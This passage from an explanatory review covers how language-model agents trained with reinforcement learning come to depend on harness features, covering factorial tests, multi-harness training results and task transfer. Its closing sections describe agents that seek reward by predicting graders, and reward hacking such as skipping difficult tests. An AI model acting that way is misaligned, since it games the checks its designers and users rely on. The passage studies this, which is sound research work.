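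Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. BabyAI was the only environment where training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score elsewhere, and this was entirely because its WebShop score fell. Its average across the other three environments rose by 1.8 points.

WebShop scores also fell when agents trained in BabyAI second. They dropped from 38.3 to 23.0 for agents trained first in TextCraft, and from 34.3 to 25.7 for those trained first in ALFWorld. But a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, improved on WebShop after training in BabyAI (from 15.3 to 28.4) and got worse on ALFWorld (from 13.2 to 4.5).

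BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and the other four environments do not. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list and couldn't choose valid actions without it. This is plausible, but BabyAI is also the only one of the five environments set on a grid, and comparing whole environments can't separate the effect of the list from the effects of BabyAI's other differences.

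### Training without the list

Two Stanford students tested the explanation in a course project. They trained the 3-billion model twice in BabyAI, with the same algorithm, tasks and settings. One agent saw the list at every step, while the other saw only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. The students then tested both agents with and without the list, in BabyAI and in ALFWorld. Scores run from 0 to 1:

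| | BabyAI, list shown | BabyAI, no list | ALFWorld, as usual | ALFWorld, list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 | |
| Trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Trained without it | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The results don't support the suspicion that training with the action list made the agent depend on it. If it had, removing the list should have hurt that agent much more than the one trained without it, but they lost 0.048 and 0.042 respectively. The untrained model lost more than either, 0.085. Training without the list also didn't improve results in ALFWorld.

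But they are too weak to refute it. The students trained each agent only once and tested it on 50 BabyAI games, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The true difference between the agents could be more than 0.1 in either direction. In ALFWorld, a score of 0.013 is one success in 80 games. The untrained model already scored that low, so training could hardly have made it worse.

The project also didn't test the larger model's loss on WebShop, which had raised the suspicion. Its agents improved by only about 0.05 in BabyAI, while the same model gained 25 points out of 100 in Xi and colleagues' experiment. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the students' agents may have learned too little to depend on anything. BabyAI also has an action that asks for the list, so an agent that wasn't shown the list automatically may still have been able to request it.

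The students suggest that BabyAI instead teaches agents to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld game, an agent that was supposed to heat an apple picked up a potato and got stuck trying to use it, but a single game is only an illustration. A better way to test the original suspicion would be to train the 7-billion-parameter model several times with the action list and several times without it, then compare the agents on WebShop.

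### A procedure for finding dependence

The students' basic approach was sound, and it generalises to other features:

1. List the nuisance factors that the agent might depend on.
2. Change one of them and preserve the task.
3. Run the agent on the same tasks before and after the change, and compare the results task by task.
4. Repeat with different random seeds.
5. Confirm the result in settings that played no part in training.

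Comparing environments feature by feature, as Xi and colleagues did, helps with the first step, as does reading transcripts of failures. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes five things that can differ between experiments on coding agents: two layers of harness, the model, the tasks, and who answers the agent's questions. Comparing two conditions that differ in both model and harness cannot isolate the effect of the harness.

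#### Preserving the task

A change that looks harmless can alter the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 percentage points. But many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting usually removed the answer options, so the copies were answering open questions. In a separate comparison, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. The 7.3-point fall therefore doesn't show that the models became less safe.

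Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. Their program presents the same set of tools in 32 ways, for example by merging several tools into one or replacing a tool's name with a meaningless code, and translates every call back into the original action. About 50,000 checks that the translated actions matched the originals exposed three errors in the program before they tested any models. They could then run the same 2,748 requests, such as setting a thermostat or planning a route, through every version. When the wording of a prompt is what varies, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method.

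Experimenters should also check that the change reached the agent. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) records both the tools available to agents and the tools they called, because the two often differed. A similar record in BabyAI would show how often agents without the list asked for it.

#### Pairing and repeating

Using the same tasks before and after a change makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 180 of 200 tasks with the original tool names and 170 with new ones. If the two results came from different sets of tasks, the drop of 5 points would have a standard error of about 3.3 points and could easily be chance. With the same tasks, the experimenter can count how many changed. If the agent lost 14 and gained 4, the standard error is

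√(14 + 4 − 10²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.1 points

and chance becomes a less likely explanation. The 182 tasks with the same result both times add very little uncertainty.

Running the same agent again shows how much its results vary under the same conditions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for each combination of conditions because noise cannot be measured from a single run. Training a new agent from a different seed shows whether the dependence comes from the training method or only from one training run.

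Repeated training runs can give very different results. Liu and colleagues trained a small model four times on the same mixture of tool versions, by having it copy correct examples. With the original tools, the four resulting models scored between 42% and 84%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language tasks with five seeds. Among the tasks it highlights, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.3 points on the most stable and 4.3 on the least stable.

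#### Confirming elsewhere

A result from one environment may not carry over to another. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in an agent's prompt to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulty. A controller then told it to continue. Average scores on a set of puzzle games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but scores on command-line tasks changed little and in no consistent direction.

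A fix for a dependence also needs testing, including on kinds of change left out of training. Liu and colleagues trained a model on seven changes to the tools, which raised its success rate on those changes by 14.6 points over the untrained model. The gain was 8.8 points on new combinations of those changes and 11.2 on a stronger version of one of them. On kinds of change left out of training, the success rate changed by only −2.4 and +1.2 points. Testing only the trained changes, or combinations of them, would have made the fix look much more effective than it was.

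### Why one change at a time can miss a dependence

The procedure so far changes a single factor. Suppose that an agent has these success rates:

| | Original layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool names | 90% | 87% |
| New tool names | 88% | 40% |

Someone who tests one change at a time sees losses of 2 and 3 points and may conclude that the agent barely depends on either factor. If the losses simply added up, the agent would succeed 85% of the time with both changes. It succeeds 40% of the time. The interaction is the difference between the effect of new names in the new layout and their effect in the original one:

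(40 − 87) − (88 − 90) = −47 + 2 = −45 points

The agent might find the right tool by its familiar name or by its familiar place in the prompt. Either cue is enough, so removing only one has little effect on its performance.

Liu and colleagues found a pair of cues that seem to work this way. Qwen3-4B, a small model, succeeded on 77% of requests with the original tools, 78% without the tools' descriptions, and about 75% when meaningless codes replaced the tools' names. The researchers conclude that names and descriptions are redundant, since the model can use either. A model with neither would have to rely on the arguments alone.

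A factorial test would find this interaction. For two factors with two levels each, it needs only one more setting than changing one factor at a time. The agent fails in that extra setting, where both factors are changed.

The four results also allow a breakdown of variance. The average success rate is 76.25%. Each factor's main effect is the average change it causes across both levels of the other factor: −24.5 points for the new names and −25.5 for the new layout. Squaring half of each main effect, and a quarter of the interaction, gives each one's part of the variance between the four settings:

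| Source | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 12.25² = 150.1 | 34% |
| Prompt layout | 12.75² = 162.6 | 37% |
| Interaction | 11.25² = 126.6 | 29% |

The names and the layout each account for about a third of the variance, although changing either one alone made almost no difference. Their main effects are large because they include the case where both changed. A large interaction is therefore a reason to look at the four separate results before interpreting the main effects.

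An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a simple difference because it combines four uncertain numbers instead of two, so each setting needs about twice as many tasks for the same precision. In this example, even 200 separate tasks per setting would give a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 45 points but not one of 5.

With many factors, an orthogonal or covering array can keep the number of settings manageable.

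### Interactions in recent evaluations

Large interactions do occur in language-model agents. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave office-assistant agents two kinds of help: documentation for services such as email and calendars, and a prompt with ten general rules. They tested some models with neither, each alone, and both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the interaction was −51 points, meaning the benefit of each kind of help was 51 points smaller when the agent already had the other. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was −9 points, which could be due to chance. Removing one kind of help at a time from the larger model would have made both look much less useful than they were.

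Changes to training can also interact. Liu and colleagues ran 36 training runs to test, among other things, the effects of covering the relevant kinds of task and including a new interface. The combined effect of these two changes was 17.6 points less than the sum of their separate effects (95% interval 9.1 to 27.0). None of the corresponding effects on an established customer-service benchmark was clearly different from zero.

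The model itself can be one of the factors. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out the usual breakdown when researchers test several models in several harnesses:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting the first three terms. It is large when a harness helps some models and hurts others. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, Gringras found that the map-reduce harness lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Averaged over those two models, the harness appears to raise scores by only 1 point. Rodionov found a similar reversal when giving agents seven practice mazes before a harder one. The practice lowered scores for agents using GPT-5.5 but raised them for agents using GPT-5.6-sol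 at one of two effort settings.

Breakdowns of variance can make a harness look unimportant. In Gringras's 60,112 evaluations, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, the harness 0.5%, and their interaction 1.5%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%.

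These shares are small partly because they describe individual outcomes, most of which are either passes or failures. Suppose an agent passes 90% of tasks in one harness and 80% in another. The variance between the harnesses is 0.05² = 0.0025, while the variance of a single result is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The harness explains only 2% of the variance, even though the agent fails twice as often in the second. A share of 0.3% is therefore compatible with differences of a few percentage points in success rate. A variance breakdown is useful for deciding which factors to examine, but measuring how much an agent depends on a factor requires comparing success rates.

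Knowing where the variance in a measurement comes from shows which kind of extra testing would help. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a method that uses a model's internal activity to measure how aware it is of being tested. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware, and this experiment reproduced both answers by changing the prompt that defines the measurement. Much of the variance came from the interaction between model and prompt, meaning that the ranking of the models depended on the prompt. Averaging over more prompts can correct that, but adding more test questions cannot.

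### Underspecification

Researchers use the term underspecification when training and testing don't show which strategy a model has learned, as with the network that sorted stars from moons. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes this problem in agents, where rewarding success on the task cannot distinguish decisions based on the task from those based on how the tools are presented.

Five models in Liu and colleagues' experiment had almost the same success rate with the original tools. The researchers then merged all the tools for a subject, such as home heating, into one. In the first version of the merged tool, the model names the operation in a separate field. In the second, it fills in only the section for that operation.

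| Model | Original tools | Merged, operation named | Merged, section filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 76% |

The original scores don't show these differences. No model is the most robust on both merged versions, since Gemma-4-12B is the best on one and the worst on the other. Qwen3-30B-A3B usually chose the right operation but called it as if it were still a separate tool. When the researchers carried out such calls instead of rejecting them, its success in the first merged version rose by 69 points.

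These models differ in size and training, so their different behaviour is not very surprising, but models with the same starting point can also behave differently. Liu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B in several ways, and three of the retrained versions each scored 81% with the original tools. When the agent had to look up a tool's arguments before using it, they scored 12%, 35% and 75%. The version that scored 12% had been trained with that interface, but under a penalty that limited how far training could change the model.

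Even the random seed can affect how training turns out. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, yet some were outliers.

A successful test for dependence therefore applies only to the model tested. Developers can reduce the testing each new model needs by using a sample of tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 100 requests per version were enough to rank the versions by difficulty fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the full results. The correlation was only 0.57 for simple instructions that tested each tool separately. Qwen3-4B, for example, followed a three-stage procedure for opening, filling in and confirming a request on 97% of the simple instructions, but succeeded on only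 28% of the real tasks that required it.

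## Language-model agents trained across 18 harnesses

Developers can train an agent in several harnesses if they worry that it will come to depend on one. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) chose their training harnesses with an orthogonal array, the kind of balanced list that Taguchi used for industrial experiments. They then tested the agents in harnesses they had not used in training.

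### Five components with three versions each

The researchers divided the harness into five components and prepared three versions of each. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the alternatives and instructed it to change one component at a time without changing the task or what the tools do.

| Component | Base version | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a description of an invented product | The same rules inside a story that gives the agent a role |
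| Tool interface | Plain names, such as "file_editor" | Related names, plus dummy tools | Meaningless codes, plus dummy tools |
| Observations | Raw tool output | Output with invented details about the servers | Output with tags for the exit code, duration and so on |
| Context management | Full history | Summary of earlier history, last five turns in full | Summary kept in a separate file, last three turns in full |
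| Workflow | No set procedure | Plan before acting | Plan, then check progress every three steps |

A harness combines one version of each of five components. Each component has three versions, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. In one, the agent reads its rules as part of a story and has to pick out the working tools from among dummies. Its tool results are wrapped in tags, it sees its last five turns in full, and it can work in any order.

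The agent can ignore the invented server details, but it has to adapt to some of the other changes. For example, if the harness summarises the history, the agent may need to write down a figure it will use later.

Bai and colleagues picked 18 of the 243 harnesses for training. Each version of a component appears in six of the 18, and each pair of versions from different components appears in exactly two. The list matches five columns of Taguchi's L18 array row for row.

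### How training used the list

Each task went through the following steps:

1. Draw one of the 18 harnesses at random.
2. Find the harness on the list that differs from it in the fewest components.
3. Train on the task in these two harnesses, in two successive training steps.

In the published list, each harness differs from its nearest neighbour in two components, and the system prompt is never one of them. For 12 of the 18 harnesses, the two components are the tool interface and the workflow. The other six have a second, equally near neighbour that differs in observations and context management instead. A randomly chosen partner would differ in about 3.5 components on average.

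The researchers trained two models from the Qwen3 family, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms. GRPO has the agent attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. PPO compares each attempt with a critic's estimate, as in the CoinRun agents. With either algorithm, the agent made 128 attempts per training step for 300 steps, or 38,400 in all. For comparison, the researchers gave other agents the same amount of training in the base harness alone.

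### Results in new harnesses

The tests covered three benchmarks of computer-based work, such as research, scheduling and handling files. The table shows average scores out of 100, first in 18 combinations from the 243 that were not on the training list, and then in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Model and algorithm | New combinations: untrained | One harness | 18 harnesses | Claude Code: untrained | One harness | 18 harnesses |
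|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion, PPO | 19.3 | 35.1 | 38.7 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30 billion, GRPO | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30 billion, PPO | 30.8 | 36.3 | 41.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Training in 18 harnesses beat training in one on every benchmark, for both models and both algorithms, though one margin was only 0.08 points.

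The new combinations were a fairly gentle test. Eight of the 18 differ from some training harness in one component and the other ten in two, and the agents had seen every version of each component during training.

Claude Code is a stronger test because it was built independently of the 243 harnesses. With GRPO, training in 18 harnesses also raised the average score in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, from 32.0 to 36.1 for the smaller model and from 36.7 to 41.2 for the larger one. Bai and colleagues also trained agents in OpenClaw and then tested them in Claude Code. These agents scored 33.4 and 36.3 after reinforcement learning, compared with 37.2 and 41.2 for the agents trained in the 18 artificial harnesses. Training in many simple harnesses therefore prepared agents better for a new product than training in one complete product did.

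Training in all 18 harnesses barely lowered performance in the original one. On ClawGym-Bench, the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the larger model trained with GRPO scored 59.63 in the base harness after training in all 18, compared with 59.82 after training only in the base harness. In the new combinations, the model trained in all 18 scored 58.60, compared with 48.12 for the one trained only in the base harness.

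Both did worse in Claude Code, at 46.02 and 49.62. *Harness-S* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents trained to keep abilities that other harnesses bring out. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, these agents beat agents trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but they still scored lower than in their own harness.

A lower score in a new harness is not proof of dependence, because the harness itself may be worse. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, make this precise by splitting an agent's performance into two parts:

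performance = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best any policy could do in that harness, and the mismatch is what this policy loses through its own poor decisions. Training in a fixed harness can change only the mismatch, while moving to a new harness can change both. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the untrained larger model scored slightly higher in Claude Code than in the new combinations (37.56 against 34.80). A low ceiling is therefore probably not the main reason the trained agents scored lower in Claude Code. More likely, part of what they learned works only within the family of 243.

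### How many harnesses, and which ones

To find out what mattered, Bai and colleagues retrained the smaller model with GRPO on different sets of harnesses, keeping the number of training steps the same:

| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench: new combinations | ClawGym-Bench: Claude Code | PinchBench: new combinations | PinchBench: Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
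| Three | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18 at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18 balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

The three harnesses together included every version of every component. Training in them produced more than half of the improvement in three of the four columns and worked about as well as training in 18 harnesses chosen at random. Training in the balanced 18 worked better than either, and better than training in all 243, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test.

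A second comparison kept the balanced list and changed how many of its harnesses each task went through:

| Harnesses per task | ClawGym-Bench: new combinations | ClawGym-Bench: Claude Code | PinchBench: new combinations | PinchBench: Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.2 | 43.2 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| One, used twice | 49.8 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| Two, paired at random | 50.5 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
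| Two, nearest | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |
| Four, nearest | 49.6 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

Agents that trained on each task in only one harness, with the harness varying between tasks, did much better than agents that used the same harness for every task. Training on each task in a second harness helped further, and repeating the task in the same harness did not account for this gain.

Four harnesses per task may have done worse than two because the agent saw fewer different tasks. At 16 tasks per step, 300 steps provide 4,800 task slots, enough for 2,400 different tasks if each appears twice, but only 1,200 if each appears four times.

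#### Why all 243 did worse than 18

Training in all 243 harnesses may have worked less well than training in 18 because it spread the practice too thinly. Each of the 18 harnesses got about 2,130 attempts, while each of the 243 would have got about 160. Both lists give each version of a component a third of the attempts, and each pair of versions from different components a ninth. The thinner spread should therefore matter only if the agent has to learn something about complete combinations, or if more variety slows learning in general, as wide ranges did for OpenAI's robot hand. In either case, an agent trained in all 243 might catch up in a longer run.

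The pairing rule could also explain the result. Among all 243 harnesses, each harness's nearest neighbour differs from it in one component, compared with two on the list of 18. Going from 18 to 243 therefore also halved how much the harness changed within a task, and the second table suggests that such changes help. Pairing harnesses that differ in two components in both sets would separate this effect from that of the number of harnesses.

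Bai and colleagues conclude that full coverage doesn't guarantee better results on a fixed budget, and that how the variety is organised matters as well as the number of harnesses. That is reasonable for runs of this length, but the experiment doesn't establish that 18 is the best number or that a full list is harmful in itself.

#### Chance and the choice of baseline

Each score is an average of three test runs, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training. The paper does not report how many times the researchers trained each model. Luck in training can have a large effect, as Liu, Tan and colleagues found when they trained one small model four times.

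The second table shows some sign of such noise. Using the same harness twice instead of once raised one score by 1.6 points and lowered another by 3.9, for no clear reason. The balanced 18 beat the random 18 by between 2.6 and 5.0 points, so some of that advantage could be chance. The comparison also used only one random list, and another might have done better or worse.

The size of the headline gain depends on which single harness serves as the baseline. The researchers trained the smaller model in three other fixed harnesses, which they chose for being far apart on the list and not for their results:

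| Training | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base harness | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Second fixed harness | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Third fixed harness | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Fourth fixed harness | 35.2 | 32.7 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |

The base harness was the worst of the four single-harness baselines. Training on 18 harnesses beat it by 8.7 points in Claude Code, but beat the second one by only 1.1. The second harness has related tool names with dummies, server details in the observations, a heavily shortened history and regular progress checks. Training under these demanding conditions may prepare an agent for Claude Code almost as well as variety does. However, choosing the best of four baselines after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, and a designer would not know in advance which one to use. In the new combinations, training on 18 harnesses still beat the best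 single harness by about 5 points.

It is also unclear which of the five components helped most, because the published scores average over all the test harnesses. The test list includes each version of each component six times, so the researchers could compare average scores for, say, plain and coded tool names. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and all three benchmarks resemble office work, so larger models and other kinds of work remain untested.

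### KAT-Coder and the choice of what to vary

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, varied harnesses in training its coding model. Its KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, describes three ways in which an agent can overfit to a harness:

- **Format:** the agent learns one way of writing tool calls and makes more errors when the format changes.
- **Context structure:** it relies on the order in which the harness arranges earlier messages.
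- **Control flow:** it relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and plans badly without these prompts.

The team gives no measurements of the three, but Mu and colleagues measured something close to the second. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on simple web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in its observations, without changing the fields' contents or the best action in any situation. The model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the menu of actions as a list did not lower the rate, which was 86.0%, but reassigning the codes for the actions lowered it to 57% to 68%.

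A model this small might be sensitive to the order of fields before any training, so the fall alone doesn't prove that training made it sensitive. Mu and colleagues also trained the model separately in each of six harnesses and tested each version in all six. In every harness, the version trained there had preferences closest to those of the best possible policy. This is better evidence that training makes a model's choices specific to its harness.

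None of the five components in Bai and colleagues' design changes the order of fields within an observation, so the balance of their list does not prevent agents from depending on that order.

The KwaiKAT Team varied the format of tool calls, the handling of history and the amount of guidance. It used one very simple harness, mini-swe-agent, because its short, uncompressed records give a clean training signal. It also used several complete products, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands, because they shorten and rearrange the history as real deployments do. When preparing training examples, the team rewrote tool names and output formats, and added faults such as missing software and cut-off output so that the model would learn to recover from them.

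*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a choice closer to Bai and colleagues'. Its developers built small harnesses with interchangeable parts because production harnesses surround the agent with safeguards, fixed procedures and long instructions. Small parts are easier to recombine and to study one at a time, but complete products add variation that developers don't have to devise themselves.

Like Bai and colleagues, the KwaiKAT Team argues that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways. Its results cannot confirm this. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2 on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 with 69.2, but the test ran in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses. The report also doesn't compare the model with one trained without harness variation.

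### Other experiments with several harnesses

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) does include such a comparison. Its researchers trained one model in a light harness called ZeroClaw, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. These are the percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt:

| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
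| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone helped a little in the other two harnesses. Training in all three helped far more, especially in Codex, and also slightly improved the results in ZeroClaw. This is a good reason to include the harness that users will have in training. But the table only covers harnesses that the second model was trained in, so it doesn't show how that model would do in a fourth.

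In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested their training in an unfamiliar harness and found no clear improvement. They started from a model that had already learned from examples and trained it further on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses, using two versions of GRPO. Average success in those four harnesses rose by 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points. In a fifth, minimal harness, it changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. The choice of harness affected success much more than the training did. Averaged over all the models tested, the success rate was 2.1% in the worst of the four training harnesses and 9.3% in the best.

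This result is limited evidence against varying harnesses. Le and colleagues did not train a model in a single harness for comparison, so they measured the benefit of the training as a whole and could not isolate the effect of variety. Their agents learned from a fixed set of recordings covering 183 tasks, whereas Bai and colleagues' agents kept making new attempts. Le and colleagues' agents also solved very few problems, so there was little successful behaviour to carry over. The study does show that training in several harnesses does not guarantee success in a new one.

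### Moving to different tasks

Changing the harness leaves the tasks the same. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in which the tasks change too. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one text environment and tested it in others. The four environments were WebShop, a simulated shop; ALFWorld, a household simulator; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. WebShop and ALFWorld also appeared in Xi and colleagues' study of BabyAI. The researchers repeated each experiment with three seeds.

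The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so for the full comparison they first taught it from examples. Reinforcement learning in any one environment then lowered its scores in all the others. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, scores elsewhere rose slightly on average. The table shows the average fall, along with two properties of the training environment:

| Training environment | Average length of a state description | Average steps per task | Average fall elsewhere |
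|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 characters | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 characters | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 characters | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 characters | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

The two environments that did the least damage combine long descriptions with long tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues call these properties state information richness and planning complexity. A failed attempt counts as 50 steps, so the measure of planning complexity partly reflects how often the model failed. Realism did not explain the ranking, because Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than the realistic household tasks.

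Four environments are too few to establish which property matters, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. The agents also learned different amounts. Success rose by 60.6 points in ALFWorld but only 20.2 in SciWorld, so the SciWorld agent may simply have changed less. To check this, the researchers continued training in Sokoban and SciWorld, and the average fall in other environments grew to 4.7 and 4.0 points, respectively. Sokoban no longer had an advantage over WebShop on this measure, though success in Sokoban had risen by more than twice as much as success in WebShop.

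#### Adding irrelevant detail

A better test is to change one property and keep the task the same. Liu, Guan and colleagues added random, irrelevant text to the descriptions, such as an extra greasy-looking mug in ALFWorld, more advertisements in WebShop, and an unreachable leaking pipe in Sokoban. They added anywhere from a few lines to about 25 sentences per description. In some experiments every episode had the extra text, and in others about half did.

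Agents trained with the extra text did better in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The average gain was 2.8 points. Some gains were much larger. After training in WebShop, for example, the success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra text and 17.0% without it. Performance in the training environment changed by no more than 4 points.

The extra text reduced the damage, but in 14 of the 15 comparisons the agent still did worse in the other environment than it had before reinforcement learning.

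The researchers take the result as causal evidence that richer descriptions help. However, their change made the descriptions both longer and more variable, and the variation could have caused the improvement, as it is meant to in domain randomization. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would isolate the effect of length. Too much text made the tasks hard to learn, so the researchers recommend adding text until training performance drops noticeably.

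Letting the model reason in writing before each action often mattered more. After training in ALFWorld with this reasoning, the model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% when it trained and acted without reasoning. The difference in ALFWorld was about 9 points, but from another starting point the model without reasoning did slightly better there.

### Competence and goals

These experiments measure whether agents can still complete tasks when the interface or the surroundings change, not which goal the agents pursue. An agent can remain skilled in a changed environment but pursue an unintended goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin.

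Bai and colleagues' 18 harnesses changed how the agent received information and acted on it, but not what counted as success. An agent might learn to produce whatever files the scoring program accepts, whether or not they are useful. If every harness uses the same scoring program, this strategy earns the same reward in all of them, so varying tool names or summaries creates no training pressure against it.

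To see what had improved, Bai and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, read 200 complete records per test harness and rate six abilities. The largest gains were in keeping track of progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors. An agent can use all three for almost any goal.

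## Reward-seeking, a strategy that varied training may favour

Reward-seeking is a general strategy in which an agent works out what the grader in each environment will reward and then does that, whatever the task's designers or users want. The grader is whatever process scores the agent's output, such as another language model or a set of automatic checks on a program. Replacing the grader would end a trick that works only on the old one, but it would not end reward-seeking, because the agent could work out what the new grader rewards.

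Varying the training conditions removes an agent's dependence only on the conditions that vary, which is why the CoinRun agents ran past the coin and why Jakobi worried about features that all versions of a simulation share. In reinforcement learning, designers can change the grader but cannot leave it out, because an episode without one produces no reward. As designers add environments, a trick that works in only one of them provides a smaller share of the total reward, while working out what the grader rewards can raise reward in all of them.

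Comparing average rewards shows why reward-seeking is hard to train away. If a grader gives 1 or 0, and gives 1 to the intended behaviour in a share *q* of episodes, a policy that always does what the designers intended earns *q* on average. A policy that always predicts the grader correctly, and can always produce what it rewards, earns 1. The intended policy's average reward minus the reward-seeker's is therefore *q* − 1, which is zero if the grader is perfect and negative if it makes mistakes. No mixture of environments can make this difference positive. The intended policy can earn more only when the reward-seeker mispredicts the grader.

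Such guesses may often be wrong, because graders differ. Schoen, who studies scheming at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that there isn't always a single thing a model could think of as "the grader". But there is one in enough environments, and models reason about it and search for it.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model can reward hack from narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

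### A toy model of competing strategies

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seeking, since an agent could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation without ever representing the idea of reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, uses a mathematical toy model to examine when training should be expected to favour reward-seeking anyway.

The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the agent reasons about reward. Four quantities determine what happens:

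- **Share:** how often the agent's attempts are reward-seeking.
- **Skill gap:** how much better those attempts do than the others, which rely on "local" skill at the task.
- **Learnability:** how quickly each kind of skill improves with practice.
- **Transfer:** how much a habit or skill learned in one environment carries over to another.

The model resembles replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use for competing types in a population. In their basic form, if *z* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, *a* their success rate and *b* the success rate of the rest, then *z* changes at a rate proportional to

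*z*(1 − *z*)(*a* − *b*)

The share of reward-seeking, *z*, grows while *a* is larger than *b*, but slowly at first if *z* is small. In the toy model, *a* and *b* also rise with practice, and both can reach 100%. Local skill usually gets most of the practice early on. If *b* catches up with *a* before *z* has grown much, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore wins if it starts ahead and local skill improves slowly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves much faster.

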